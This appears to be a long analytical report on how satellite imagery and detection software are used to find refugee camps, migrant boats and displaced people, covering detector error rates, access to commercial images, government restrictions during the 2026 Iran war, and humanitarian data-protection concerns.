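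A better detector might raise only one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometres and find 80% of small boats. If an agency ran it on 50,000 square kilometres of sea, roughly the area of Slovakia, where ten migrants' boats were under way, it would find eight of them and raise 50 false alarms, so only 14% of its 58 detections would be real. A patrol that checked the detections at random would visit about seven positions for each boat it found, and would not be sent to the other two boats. If there were 100 boats in the same area, the detector would find 80 and still raise 50 false alarms, so 62% of its detections would be real. A vendor that measures precision, the share of detections that are real, in busy waters will therefore overstate it for quiet ones.

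Comparing the list with AIS removes cargo ships and ferries, but not breaking waves or small boats without transponders. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) counts fishing fleets and local traffic among these small boats. If 40 such boats were fishing in the search area, the detector would also report 32 of them, and 8 of the 90 "dark" detections would be migrants' boats.

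### From shelters to people

Shelters don't move, so an analyst can check them against maps made on the ground. Ahn, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Reduced Accessibility to WASH Facilities in Rohingya Refugee Camps*, mapped shelters in the 33 camps at Cox's Bazar, where more than 1.1 million people live on 24 square kilometres. (WASH stands for water, sanitation and hygiene.) They trained one network on shelter outlines that humanitarian mapping teams had drawn by hand, then used it to label more images. They cleaned up these labels with Meta's Segment Anything model and trained a second network on them. The second network had a precision of 75.8% and a recall of 77.0%. An older type of network that other teams had used on refugee shelters had slightly higher recall (79.1%) but lower precision (65.2%).

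These percentages almost certainly measure roof area, not the number of shelters. In a crowded camp, software that merges two neighbouring roofs into one can get the area right but undercount the shelters.

A population estimate can depend more on the assumed household size than on the detector's errors. In a hypothetical camp, software reports 10,000 shelters, and tests there give it 95% precision and 90% recall. About 9,500 of the detections are real, and they make up 90% of the shelters, so the camp has about 10,600. At four people per shelter, that is about 42,000 people, and at six, about 63,000. Correcting for the detector's errors raises the shelter count by about 6%, while assuming six people per shelter instead of four raises the population estimate by 50%.

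False detections and missed shelters can also cancel out in a total while remaining as errors on the map. If the percentages for Cox's Bazar applied to whole shelters, 10,000 detections would imply about 9,800 real ones, which is close enough for ordering food. But almost a quarter of the mapped positions would have no shelter, and the map would omit almost a quarter of the real ones. These errors matter less to a planner who needs a total than to a water driver or a patrol that needs exact locations.

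*Validity and feasibility of a satellite imagery-based method for rapid estimation* (Checchi, Stewart and colleagues, 2013) is still the best check on the whole method. It covered 11 sites where a census, registration or similar ground work had already established the population. Two analysts counted the structures in satellite images by eye, without knowing the ground figures or each other's counts. The team multiplied the average count by occupancy figures from published reports. The result was within 10% of the ground figure at four sites and wrong by 40% or more at four others. The table shows five of the 11 sites.

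| Site | Estimate | Ground figure | Error | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kakuma, Kenya | 88,457 | 90,457 | −2% | Most homes were easy to tell apart |
| Bairro Esturro, Mozambique | 8,940 | 9,523 | −6% | Too few buildings, but too many people in each |
| Mugunga III, DR Congo | 2,986 | 1,969 | +52% | Abandoned tents and debris looked like occupied tents |
| Sherkole, Ethiopia | 8,355 | 13,958 | −40% | The only occupancy report gave an implausible 3.1 people |
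| Champs-de-Mars, Haiti | 12,513 | 23,214 | −46% | Analysts saw about half of the shelters |

The paper's abstract calls the Ethiopian and Haitian errors overestimates, but its own figures show that the method missed 40 to 48% of the people there. The result for Bairro Esturro is close to the truth partly because two errors cancelled out. Occupancy data were hard to find everywhere. Only five of the team's 38 reports measured people per structure. Most of the others gave household size, but one household may use two huts or share one. Searching for these reports took 47% of the working time, while counting took 24%. Software that counted instantly would have saved about a quarter of the work without reducing the larger uncertainty about occupancy.

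Occupancy also changes. Ahn and colleagues found that shelter area at Cox's Bazar stopped growing after 2020 while the population continued to rise, so living space fell from 8.52 square metres per person in 2020 to 7.33 in 2025. Applying the 2020 figure to the 2025 images would have missed 14% of the population, or about 150,000 people. In the 2017 emergency, when people were arriving from Myanmar and a count from above was most useful, each person had only 3.74 square metres. Applying the 2020 figure to images from that time would have missed more than half of them.

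Drone pictures give better results, at least near the places in the software's training images. The network in *Estimating Displaced Populations from Overhead* was trained with headcounts from the Rohingya camps and had an average error of 7.41% on camp images held back from training. But these came from the same district and two years as the training images, so the test does not show how accurate the network would be at a different level of crowding.

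Images also leave out most of what matters about how people live. Ahn and colleagues estimated that women in the camps had about 27% poorer access than men to water pumps, latrines and bathing cubicles. Satellite images supplied the positions of the shelters, but the estimate also depends on a survey in which a quarter of women said they felt unsafe using communal latrines at night.

### When the place changes

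Detectors can become much less accurate in unfamiliar places. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues, 2026) compared two car detectors on satellite images of the Middle East. An existing model found 20% of the cars, and 43% of its detections were false. A model trained on more than 100,000 labelled vehicles from 54 cities in the region found 68%, and 11% of its detections were false.

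The team then counted cars in 1,818 images of 28 Syrian cities, taken between 2009 and 2023, as a sign of people leaving or returning. In al-Bab, the number of cars fell after the battle for the town began in November 2016 and rose again after it ended. The team describes the parallels as plausible and the analysis as preliminary, which seems right, because they started from displacements that aid agencies had already recorded and do not report how often car counts fell when nobody was fleeing. In Aleppo, the count dropped in September 2017 because the images covered less of the city. The method also depends on people having cars, so Al-Emadi and colleagues consider it less relevant to Africa and to the Venezuelans who left their country on foot.

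Estimates of poverty transfer even less well. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team from the UN refugee agency, Chalmers University and the World Bank, started with a model trained on surveys of about 1.2 million households in 36 African countries. The team first applied the model unchanged to areas of South Sudan, Zambia and Cameroon where refugees live. Its R², the share of the variation in survey results that a model accounts for, was close to zero or negative. A negative value means the model did worse than giving every place the average score.

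After the team retrained the model on surveys of displaced people and their neighbours, R² on areas held back for testing rose to 0.62 in South Sudan, 0.44 in Zambia and 0.28 in Cameroon. Results were best in South Sudan partly because it had the most survey data. The model still rated the poorest places too high and the better-off ones too low, so an agency that used it to choose the neediest areas would probably overlook some of them. Each estimate covers a square 6.72 km across, which is larger than most camps, so the model gives no information about a particular family.

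Tingzon, De Guzman and colleagues (2020) tested for this problem in *Mapping New Informal Settlements using Machine Learning and Time Series Satellite Images*, a study of Venezuelan settlements in Colombia that Frontex reused as an example of migration monitoring. They began with 36 settlements that field workers had visited in nine municipalities. They combined the Sentinel-2 images from each two-year period into one, mainly to remove cloud. For every pixel, the software received 66 measurements of colour and plant cover from 2015 to 2020, and learned which patterns in these measurements indicated a new settlement. The team trained it on eight municipalities and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until they had tested it on all nine.

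The paper reports precision and recall only as curves, with no single figure, so its results are hard to compare with others. Precision was much lower in Maicao and Soacha than elsewhere. The false alarms came from cloud, cleared land and new formal housing. Soacha had only one confirmed settlement, covering 347 pixels, so its score is weak evidence of how well the method works there.

The software ranked places to check. People looked at the highest-ranked areas in sharper Google Earth images, and local contributors to a phone app called Premise then visited the likely ones to find out whether Venezuelans lived there. The images could not show this because Colombia also has millions of citizens displaced by its own armed conflict, who may build the same kind of houses. Frontex writes that the method enabled aid groups and local authorities to allocate help better. Tingzon and colleagues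 wrote only that the results would be used in this way, and they were still setting up the visits at the time.

There is less evidence on how the seasons affect detection. The Colombian false alarms suggest one problem, because a program that looks for plants giving way to bare ground may mistake a dry season for building work. Blending two years of images smooths out the seasons, but a settlement may then be many months old before it appears. A detector that works on single images lacks this smoothing, so its user would need to label some shelters in both the wet and the dry season and compare the scores.

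### Following something that moves

A new trail on land shows that people use a route and roughly when they began, but not who they are. Vehicles are large enough to follow for a short time. *Deep Vehicle Detection in Satellite Video* (2022) tested software on video with pixels about 1 metre wide, including footage of Khartoum and of Agadez, a city in Niger on the route that many migrants take to Libya. The software detected moving vehicles, but in footage of Las Vegas they were so small that drawing a box around one added nothing to marking its position with a dot. *Vehicle Perception from Satellite* (2024) adds that results differ widely from city to city and that the satellite's motion allows "only a brief gaze" at each. A satellite 500 km up stays within 45 degrees of overhead for little more than two minutes, during which a truck at 50 km/h covers about 2 km. Even with 15 evenly spaced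 passes a day, the next look would come 96 minutes later, when the truck could be 80 km away. On a busy road, the second picture would not show which truck was the same one.

Ships are easier to recognise from one image to the next. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes software on the satellite CogniSAT-6 that matches vessels between two images. The researchers tested it on the ground with 999 vessel data points and then in orbit with 242. In scenes with 5 to 30 vessels off Long Beach in California, all the matches that could be checked against ship broadcasts were correct, a precision of 1.0. Scores were lower in crowded anchorages, where similar ships lie close together.

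Border agencies most want to follow ships that do not broadcast, but broadcasts cannot confirm the matches for those ships. The researchers report that the unconfirmed pairs agreed in type, size and position, which is good evidence of a match for a freighter at anchor. The same test would probably mistake one migrant inflatable for another, because inflatables often look alike and constantly change position.

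### How a location becomes a name

Satellite images reveal more when an agency combines them with records about people. Phone data are the most obvious choice, because networks log which mast each handset connects to.

Satellite images can help police identify people by showing where and when to check phone records. Suppose an image shows a new camp near a border, and the police obtain the records of the nearest phone mast. It served 2,000 phones that night, 60 of which belong to people in the camp. A week later, another image shows a similar group of tents 40 km away, and the police obtain the records of the mast there. If all 60 phones from the camp were near the second mast that night, along with 1% of the other 1,940, then 79 phones appear in both sets of records. About three quarters of them belong to people from the camp. Where the law requires people to register SIM cards, the phone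 company can supply the names.

Relief researchers use similar data but learn less about people from it. *Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement in Ukraine* (2025) used smartphone locations to estimate how many people had moved, but the data did not show who they were or why they had left. Phone data can also miss people. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (2026) estimated that 6.5% of the people of Aparri, a town in the Philippines, had left during a disaster, but the official count of displaced people was 15.5%. The phone method detected only moves to another municipality, while officials also counted people sheltering within the town. An agency that knew where the shelters were could correct some of the undercount. A security service with access to the phone company's records could also look up individuals.

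Drones and informants can close the gap in other ways. A drone can stay above a camp that a satellite has found, follow a car that leaves it, and film the driver getting out. An informant may know who left a village and when, but not where they are now. An image can show whether a group has appeared where the informant expected. Frontex describes tracking a vessel by satellite, then by coastal radar or drones as it nears the shore. It also describes a balloon that stayed over the southern US border for weeks, taking images and intercepting communications. It gives no case in which these methods led to a named person, so its report is evidence that agencies can combine these sources, but not of how often they identify migrants this way.

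Human rights investigators combine sources too, as the Yale lab did when it matched a fighters' video from El Fasher with a satellite image. In *Tracking atrocities in Sudan*, a 2023 interview in The Record, the lab's director, Nathaniel Raymond, calls the general technique a "mosaic effect". For an earlier project on Sudan, his team combined satellite images with news reports, aid agencies' reports, and maps of herders' seasonal routes from anthropology books of the 1930s and 1950s.

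### What a mistake costs

In 2011, during that earlier project, Raymond's team thought it saw a large force of infantry moving through a mountain pass towards a village. When the team asked for a second opinion, a colleague from a satellite imagery company said it was a herd of longhorn cattle. The team did all of its analysis by hand, but software can inherit this kind of mistake because people label the images it learns from. Frontex writes that when a ground radar picks up movement, a satellite image can show whether people or wildlife caused it, but the team's mistake in Sudan is a reason to doubt that it always can.

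Raymond's team caught the error before anyone acted on it. A relief worker who acts on such a mistake often finds out within a day. If she sends a water truck to a camp that doesn't exist, the driver reports an empty field, and she loses the fuel and some of the water. Missing a real camp is worse, because no driver goes there and nobody reports the people waiting.

When a border agency acts on a false detection, much of the harm falls on other people. A patrol that stops the wrong boat loses an hour, while the fisherman aboard may lose a day's catch. In the phone example, 19 people could face questioning or arrest because they drove along the same road twice, and they may never learn how the police chose them. If an air force had made the mistake about the cattle and attacked, it could have killed the herders.

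Even for migrants, it is not clear which error is worse. The passengers in the two boats that the radar missed may have wanted to cross unseen, and a Libyan cutter is less likely to reach them. But if an engine fails, nobody is searching for them.

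## Who can obtain the images, and how states and armed groups use them

For more than a decade, only the American and Soviet governments had satellite photographs of other countries, and both kept them secret. NASA began offering Landsat images to anyone in 1972, with pixels about 80 metres wide, and a French company followed in 1986 with pixels of 10 metres. In 1999 an American company launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to record details about 1 metre across. Private buyers can now order images with 30 cm resolution, so a charity and a secret police force can buy the same picture of a camp. But a government can pay for far more pictures and often has other records to combine with them.

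### The end of a government monopoly

Independent analysts now have abilities that until recently only states had, the Stanley Center, an American policy foundation, observed after a 2019 workshop on the ethics of their work. It describes an analyst who obtained a commercial image of Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant 48 hours after the March 2011 tsunami. She saw at once that the damage was far worse than the government's 25 km evacuation zone implied, and believed she might be the only person with the image. Publishing it might have warned residents or added to the chaos. She had four hours to decide, and sent it privately to contacts in several governments and non-governmental organisations.

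The case for selling images widely rests on people in her position and on records like those from El Fasher and Xinjiang. A government that burns villages or builds camps now has to assume that someone outside its control has date-stamped pictures of them. Buyers can check on democratic governments too. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, commercial images soon helped journalists establish what American strikes had done to civilian sites. The images also showed more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

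In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, listed ways private users of satellite images could complicate foreign policy, such as publishing information on active military operations or providing intelligence to third parties.

### Advantages that governments keep

Governments and their armed forces are the biggest clients of commercial satellite operators, according to *Tracking human rights violations with no certain access to satellite data* (2024), an article in a Canadian peace research institute's magazine, The Ploughshares Monitor. Clients this large can reserve a satellite's time. Germany's Interior Ministry, for example, has bought exclusive use of high-resolution satellites, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026). A federal mapping agency will pass the images to civil authorities. The ministry also oversees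 the police who guard Germany's borders, so border officers could be among the users.

Many governments also have their own satellites. In August 2019 a commercial satellite photographed smoke rising from an explosion at Iran's Imam Khomeini Space Center. The next day President Trump tweeted a sharper picture of the accident, which the Stanley Center thinks may have come from a classified American source. Smaller powers have partly caught up. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) lists two Turkish satellites with a resolution finer than 1 metre. China launched a satellite for Sudan in 2019, and Sudan's ruling council mentioned military needs among the satellite's purposes.

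Cheap automated analysis probably helps governments more than it helps the people who monitor them, because governments have more images than they can examine. Vantor's fleet can photograph 6 million square kilometres in a day. If an analyst can search 100 square kilometres an hour, searching that area would take 7,500 analysts eight hours each. An investigator who has bought three images, each covering 10 km by 10 km, can search them all in an afternoon. She needs more images, which better software can't supply.

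Most satellite images are not free, but Sentinel and NASA satellites provide free images of whole regions. Software that searches these images lets a small team find a burned village even if the team had no reason to look there.

Security services also need images sooner than monitors do. An investigator documenting a massacre can use a picture that arrives two weeks late, but an officer chasing a convoy cannot. Commercial sales have therefore weakened governments' control over the record of past events more than their advantage in following events as they happen, which they need to do to find and stop people.

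### Commercial images in the hands of armies and armed groups

In August 2022 a Ukrainian charity, the Serhiy Prytula Foundation, used money it had raised for drones to buy Ukraine's armed forces the use of an ICEYE radar satellite. The foundation and ICEYE both announced the deal, making it a clear example of an army using a commercial satellite.

Evidence of purchases for the Russian side comes from governments and the press. In January 2023 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Chinese company Spacety, saying it had supplied radar images of places in Ukraine, through a Russian firm, to support the mercenary group Wagner. A sanctions notice is a formal finding, but the Treasury does not have to publish its evidence. In October 2023 the news agency AFP reported seeing a November 2022 contract under which a Chinese firm sold two satellites already in orbit to a company tied to Wagner's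 founder for about $30 million. The contract is strong evidence of a deal, though it does not show what Wagner's fighters did with the images.

In April 2025 the US State Department accused Chang Guang, the Chinese company behind the Jilin-1 satellites, of directly supporting attacks on American interests by Yemen's Houthi movement. Chang Guang called this a fabrication. The accusation is less certain than the Wagner contract because the department released no images or orders to support it.

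American companies may have unknowingly supplied images to Russia. Graeme Wood reported in *The Atlantic* in 2024 that Ukrainian officials had noticed repeated orders to American satellite companies for images of remote sites, such as an airfield near Myrhorod, shortly before Russian missiles hit them. The officials suspected that Russia was buying through third parties. Journalists, analysts and allied governments also order images of airfields during a war, so the pattern is weak evidence unless orders rose more at sites Russia then struck than at similar sites it did not. The companies could check this in their sales records.

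In the Iran war, American officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran had used commercial images to choose targets. According to Kelevitch, *The Washington Post* located 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published and checked 109 of them against free Sentinel-2 images. The newspaper counted damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. The images show that Iran could assess its strikes afterwards, but they do not establish who took them or whether Iran had similar ones before it fired.

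Armed groups without satellites or large budgets have used free image archives. British officers in Basra said in 2007 that they had found printed Google Earth pictures of their bases in insurgents' homes. The same year, a commander of the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, a Palestinian armed group, told *The Guardian* that his men used Google Earth to choose rocket targets in Israel. Such pictures were often months or years old, but they could still be used to locate fixed sites such as barracks.

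Publishing analysis of satellite images can also risk helping armed groups. In January 2012 rebels in Sudan's South Kordofan captured 29 Chinese road workers. The Satellite Sentinel Project had recently published an analysis of road building in the area, and Nathaniel Raymond and other former staff later publicly asked whether their work had helped the rebels. Nobody has shown that it did, and the rebels lived nearby and could have seen the road for themselves.

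Sales of intelligence technology to security services often leave little public trace. Intelligence Online's *De très secrets contrats de renseignement israélo-américains exposés par un courtier mécontent* (2026) reports on one that became public only because of a dispute over commissions. A broker who connects Israel's defence ministry with American suppliers is suing Spire, an American company whose satellites mainly collect radio signals, for allegedly failing to pay him. The lawsuit is evidence that such brokers exist, but it does not establish that Israel bought images.

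### Dissidents, protesters and minorities

A satellite is a poor tool against a street protest. The police already know where the crowd is and want to know who is in it, which no commercial satellite image can show. The best-known cases involve equipment much closer to the ground:

- In Moscow, police used face recognition on the city's cameras to detain protesters, as Reuters found in 2023 by reviewing court cases.
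- In Iran, UN investigators reported in 2025 that the authorities used drones to look for women without headscarves, and face recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university.
- In Albania, police used drones to disperse anti-government protests in November 2026, according to Militarnyi.

China's surveillance of the Uyghurs is the most thoroughly documented of any minority, and it too relies on data collected on the ground. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang and found in 2019 that the system behind it combined data from phones, checkpoints, cameras and officers' visits to homes. In 2017, one prefecture also ordered drivers to install trackers that use BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. Navigation satellites take no photographs. They send out timing signals, from which a tracker calculates its position, although reports sometimes call such tracking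 satellite surveillance.

Phone data has also replaced images for tracking whole populations. In October 2023, Israeli officers showed *The New York Times* a system that used signals from more than a million phones to estimate how many people had left northern Gaza. Satellite images of roads and tents would have been slower and less precise, since Israel could obtain the phone data directly.

Satellites are more useful to a government for finding people who live together somewhere remote and leave marks on the land than for finding a dissident hiding in a city flat. The camps near Melilla are one example, and coca farming in Colombia is another. For more than two decades the UN drug office and the Colombian government have mapped coca fields from satellite images. Until 2015 police aircraft also sprayed herbicide on coca, often on land belonging to poor farmers and to indigenous and Afro-Colombian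 communities. A field of several thousand square metres covers dozens of pixels even in a 10-metre image, and it stays in place until aircraft can reach it.

Public cases may understate how often security services use satellite imagery to locate dissidents' hideouts, because a service that succeeded would have no reason to announce it. But tracking a phone would usually be quicker and cheaper.

### Licences, shutter control and exclusive purchase

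An American company needs a federal licence to operate an imaging satellite. The licence can let the government order the company to stop taking or releasing images of an area for reasons of national security or foreign policy, a power called shutter control. The Commerce Department narrowed this power in 2020 by exempting satellites whose images are no better than what foreign companies already sell. An order to an American company achieves little if the customer can get an equivalent picture from a Chinese or European one.

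Other countries use their licences in similar ways. Canada's Remote Sensing Space Systems Act allows the government to suspend or cancel an operator's licence if its activity would harm the country's international relations. This power could cover the sale of an embarrassing picture of an ally, and the possibility alone may discourage a company from selling one. The Ploughshares Monitor reports that some operators censor themselves for fear of repercussions from their home governments.

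A government can also buy exclusive rights to images to keep them from others. When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in 2001, the Pentagon spent millions of dollars on exclusive rights to commercial images of the effects. It already had the legal power of shutter control, but buying the rights was apparently an easier way to keep the images from the press. This was practical because Ikonos was the only commercial satellite providing such sharp images of Afghanistan. Today the Pentagon would have to buy exclusive rights from several American companies and their foreign competitors.

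### The cap on images of Israel

Israel is the only country for which the United States limits the detail of American companies' satellite images. A 1996 law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, bars the companies from collecting or selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from commercial sources elsewhere. Regulators set the limit at a resolution of 2 metres and applied it to the Palestinian territories as well.

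The US limit on the resolution of satellite images of Israel stayed at 2 metres long after much more detailed images from the French-built Pléiades satellites went on sale. Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley, archaeologists at Oxford, argued in 2018 that the availability of these images meant the law's wording required a change, and in 2020 the regulators lowered the limit to 40 cm. A tent 4 metres square covers 4 pixels at 2 metres, 100 pixels at 40 cm and about 180 at 30 cm, so an investigator working under the present limit loses some detail but can usually still see the tent.

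The cap applies only to American operators, and it is not the only obstacle. Micah Farfour, who advises Amnesty International on satellite images, told The Ploughshares Monitor she was concerned that companies and public map platforms had degraded images of key areas in Israel more than the law required.

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, some companies also restricted human rights groups' access to new images. Planet delayed its high-resolution images of Gaza by 30 days, according to Particle News, which cites AFP. A month's delay has little effect on counts of destroyed buildings, because the ruins will still be there, but it is much more serious for counts of tents, because Israel's army repeatedly ordered people in Gaza to move. An aid planner with a month-old image could be looking at a camp that had already emptied.

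### Ukraine's accounts in March 2025

In March 2025 the United States cut off Ukraine's army, which depended on American help, from a source of commercial satellite images without using shutter control. The Trump administration had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. On 7 March Maxar, now called Vantor, confirmed that the government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, an online service through which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gives American and allied users commercial images that the United States has bought. The United States lifted the pause after talks with Ukraine in Saudi Arabia on 11 March.

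The government needed no special legal power because it was the customer, deciding whom to share its purchases with. Ukraine could still obtain images that it or its supporters had bought elsewhere, such as ICEYE's. But new orders take time to arrange, and an army that loses its main supply for a few days may lose track of units that move in that time. Relief agencies and research groups that get images free through a government contract face the same risk, usually with less money for a substitute.

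### The restrictions of the Iran war

The largest restrictions so far began in March 2026. The table lists the main steps taken by Planet and by the European Union, whose Sentinel images are normally available for free within hours.

| Date in 2026 | Source of images | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet | 96-hour delay over the Gulf states |
| 10 March | Planet | 14-day delay, extended to all of Iran and allied bases |
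| 28 March | EU | 24-hour delay over the eastern Mediterranean, Gaza and part of the West Bank |
| 4 April | Planet | No general release of images taken since 9 March |
| 15 July | EU | 24-hour delay over the Gulf of Oman |

A researcher who had viewed Planet's images of the Iranian coast on 5 March found a day later that they were no longer available, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising *The Economist*. Vantor also restricted images of the region, but said it was following its own policies.

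Shakil (2026), reporting for Reuters, writes that the April restriction followed a US government request that all satellite image providers withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely. Planet's email to customers, quoted in the Free Press Journal, says that the government asked companies to do this "voluntarily", so on that wording it was not a shutter-control order. *US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request* reports that Planet then released images case by case, for urgent needs or when it judged release to be in the public interest. A human rights group therefore had to persuade a supplier that its work served the public before it could see the images.

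Ballinger and Toombs (2026), in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, argue that companies comply because the government is their biggest customer, so its pressure carries a lot of weight. Ollie Ballinger is a researcher who lost access himself, and the piece is an opinion video, but the structure of the market supports his argument. It also explains why an administration might prefer a request to an order. An order under a licence is a legal decision that a company or newspaper could challenge in court, while a company's agreement to a request leaves them much less to challenge.

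The restrictions extended beyond American bases to Gaza and southern Lebanon. News outlets told TheWrap that the loss could seriously hamper their work (*Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*). *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises Ballinger and Toombs's account of what was lost, including a 2023 tool that tracks destruction in Gaza by combining European satellite data with high-resolution American photographs. The European data can still show that a building has probably collapsed, but without the photographs investigators struggle to tell what kind of building it was and what weapon hit it. Aid workers also lose a way to assess displaced people's needs and the safety of their camps.

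SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had begun restoring its Middle East images over the summer. According to the reseller Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, the zones where suppliers would not deliver had also affected some places in Europe and North America, but had shrunk significantly by October. Access was still partial in November. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government. The plan could give officials more influence over what those companies sell to other customers.

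### Europe's unannounced delays

The EU's delays are shorter, but it publicly announced only one of them and then withdrew the notice. On 26 May, American officials asked for a delay in releasing images of the Gulf, according to Voice of Vienna's *EU: Satellite Images Delayed as U.S. Tightens Grip on Iran War Coverage* (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on 13 July, but declared the decision null and void two weeks after publishing it. In *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, written for the investigative group Bellingcat, Williams (2026) analysed when new images became available and found that the delay had continued.

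Williams also found that the delay covered Gaza and had already run for seven months without any announcement. When Israeli forces demolished homes in Hebron, a satellite photographed the city on 26 October, but the image of its western half did not appear until the next day. An EU spokesperson told Bellingcat that the delay was a response to the wider war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbours, and was unrelated to events in Gaza.

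A 24-hour delay makes a modest difference to most monitors. Sentinel-2 passes over a place every five days, so its newest available picture is on average two and a half days old, and the delay raises this to three and a half. The delay is acceptable for documenting demolitions, but it prevents a reporter from checking an army's statement on the same day.

### Keeping fresh images from attackers

The companies withhold images mainly because an enemy could use them to attack. Planet said in March that it wanted to keep adversaries from using its pictures tactically, according to eNCA's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*. Providers also cite the safety of civilians, according to Particle News. An industry expert gives another motive in The Ploughshares Monitor, saying that misuse of images in one place could affect a company's ability to deliver them in others.

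The argument is strong for ships, because even a short delay makes an image almost useless for aiming at a moving one. An aircraft carrier is about 330 metres long, so it spans some 33 pixels even in a free Sentinel-2 image. But three hours later, at 20 knots, it could be anywhere within 110 km of where it was photographed, and after a day anywhere within nearly 900 km. Williams asked the EU whether the American vessels in the eastern Mediterranean were the reason for its delay there, and the spokesperson declined to comment.

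Air bases are different because an attacker can locate a runway without a new image. New images would mainly show which aircraft are parked there that day and whether the previous day's missile hit. Planet's 14-day delay would withhold both, which is a military benefit and explains why a delay of hours would not satisfy the Pentagon. But this reasoning does not justify withholding images indefinitely. A three-month-old image of a damaged hangar is of little use to an attacker, while an image of the same age may be the only independent evidence of what happened to a school.

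The restrictions also work only if other sellers cooperate. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, says that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places after American companies stopped, according to Militarnyi. Iran could probably buy from these sellers or receive images from a friendly government. Newspapers and charities can buy Chinese images too, but may face sanctions rules and doubts, including from editors, about the seller's honesty. Because of such limits, the *Post*'s reporters had to begin their count of damaged American bases with pictures that Iran had chosen to publish.

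A narrower policy could keep most of the protection. Companies could delay images of bases and warships by days or weeks, release everything after a fixed period, and exempt places such as Gaza from the delay unless allied forces were there. Monitors would then know when to expect an image. At present, a researcher who finds no recent image often cannot tell whether the cause is cloud, a lack of orders or a government request. The European Commission confirmed on 5 November that it uses "restrictive measures", according to AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026), but would not confirm which territories they cover. Its spokesperson said such procedures stay unpublished unless the Council decides otherwise.

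## What humanitarian data-protection guidance asks of those who use satellite images

Planet and the European Union delayed images of the Middle East because an enemy might use them. Relief groups have a similar worry about their own work. Someone who wants to attack a camp has to find it among the millions of images that suppliers hold. A map published by a relief group spares an attacker that search, because it shows where the people are, roughly how many there are and which road leads to them.

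On 7 January 2022 a drone strike hit a school in Dedebit, in the Tigray region of Ethiopia, and killed dozens of the displaced people living there. Human Rights Watch later published a commercial satellite image, taken six days before the strike, that shows tents in the schoolyard. Anyone who bought the image promptly could have found the camp before the attack, though it is not evidence that the attackers used satellites to choose their target.

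The danger of revealing a location depends on the setting. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), explains in *Introducing the Working Draft of the OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* that the location of a clinic can expose patients and staff to attack during a war. After a natural disaster, the same location would probably not be sensitive. Relief groups therefore cannot rely on a fixed list of facts to keep secret.

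### The Satellite Sentinel Project

Some of the most influential guidance comes from people who had run one project, the Satellite Sentinel Project. The actor George Clooney and the campaigner John Prendergast launched it two weeks before southern Sudan's independence vote in January 2011, to monitor the border between north and south. Many observers feared the vote would restart a civil war that had killed about two million people. Clooney's charity Not On Our Watch paid for the project. DigitalGlobe, an American company that later became part of Maxar, supplied the images, and the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, a university research centre, interpreted them. Prendergast's advocacy group, the Enough Project, published the reports and used them in its campaigns.

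The team wanted to warn civilians of attacks, record destruction for later investigations and discourage both sides from fighting by letting them know that someone was watching. The project issued 28 reports in 18 months, according to *Grave Oversight*, a podcast episode about it. Its director of operations, Nathaniel Raymond, now runs the Yale lab that monitored El Fasher.

*While We Watched* (Raymond, Davies and colleagues, 2013) describes how the analysts gave every news report and witness account a time and a position, then compared these with new images, often within 24 hours. They measured each vehicle, checked its size against lists of the armies' equipment, and wrote only that it was "consistent with" a type of tank. In July 2011 they reported evidence of mass graves at Kadugli while killings there were reportedly still going on. They also learned to look for signs of a coming attack,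 such as the heavy transporters that carry armoured vehicles, and in September 2011 they warned of an imminent assault on the town of Kurmuk.

Sudan's army and its opponents could also read the warnings. A report that tanks are heading for a town may give residents time to leave, but it could also tell the other side's gunners where the tanks are and show the tank commander which of his movements outsiders can see. The risk grew as the images became more recent.

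According to *Building data responsibility into humanitarian action* (Raymond, Al Achkar and colleagues, 2016), the team removed all coordinates from the images it published and edited out well-known landmarks, but never believed that these steps eliminated the danger. By the end, the analysts could not tell when the project had reduced a threat and when it had made one worse. Harvard saw no responsible way to manage the risk and left in June 2012. Its partners carried on and were still publishing images of South Sudan in January 2014, according to SatNews' *DigitalGlobe + Satellite Sentinel Project View South Sudan's Hell From 300 Miles Up* (2014).

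Neither account by the former staff names a person who came to harm because of a report. Some of them later wondered whether a report was connected to the kidnapping of 29 Chinese road workers in 2012, but no link has been proven. The Centre for Humanitarian Data concedes in *Three Areas for Collective Action with Data Responsibility* that specific cases of harm from humanitarian data "are not well documented". Such harm may be rare, but it may also be nearly impossible to trace, because a commander who used a charity's map would have no reason to mention it and the survivors would not know.

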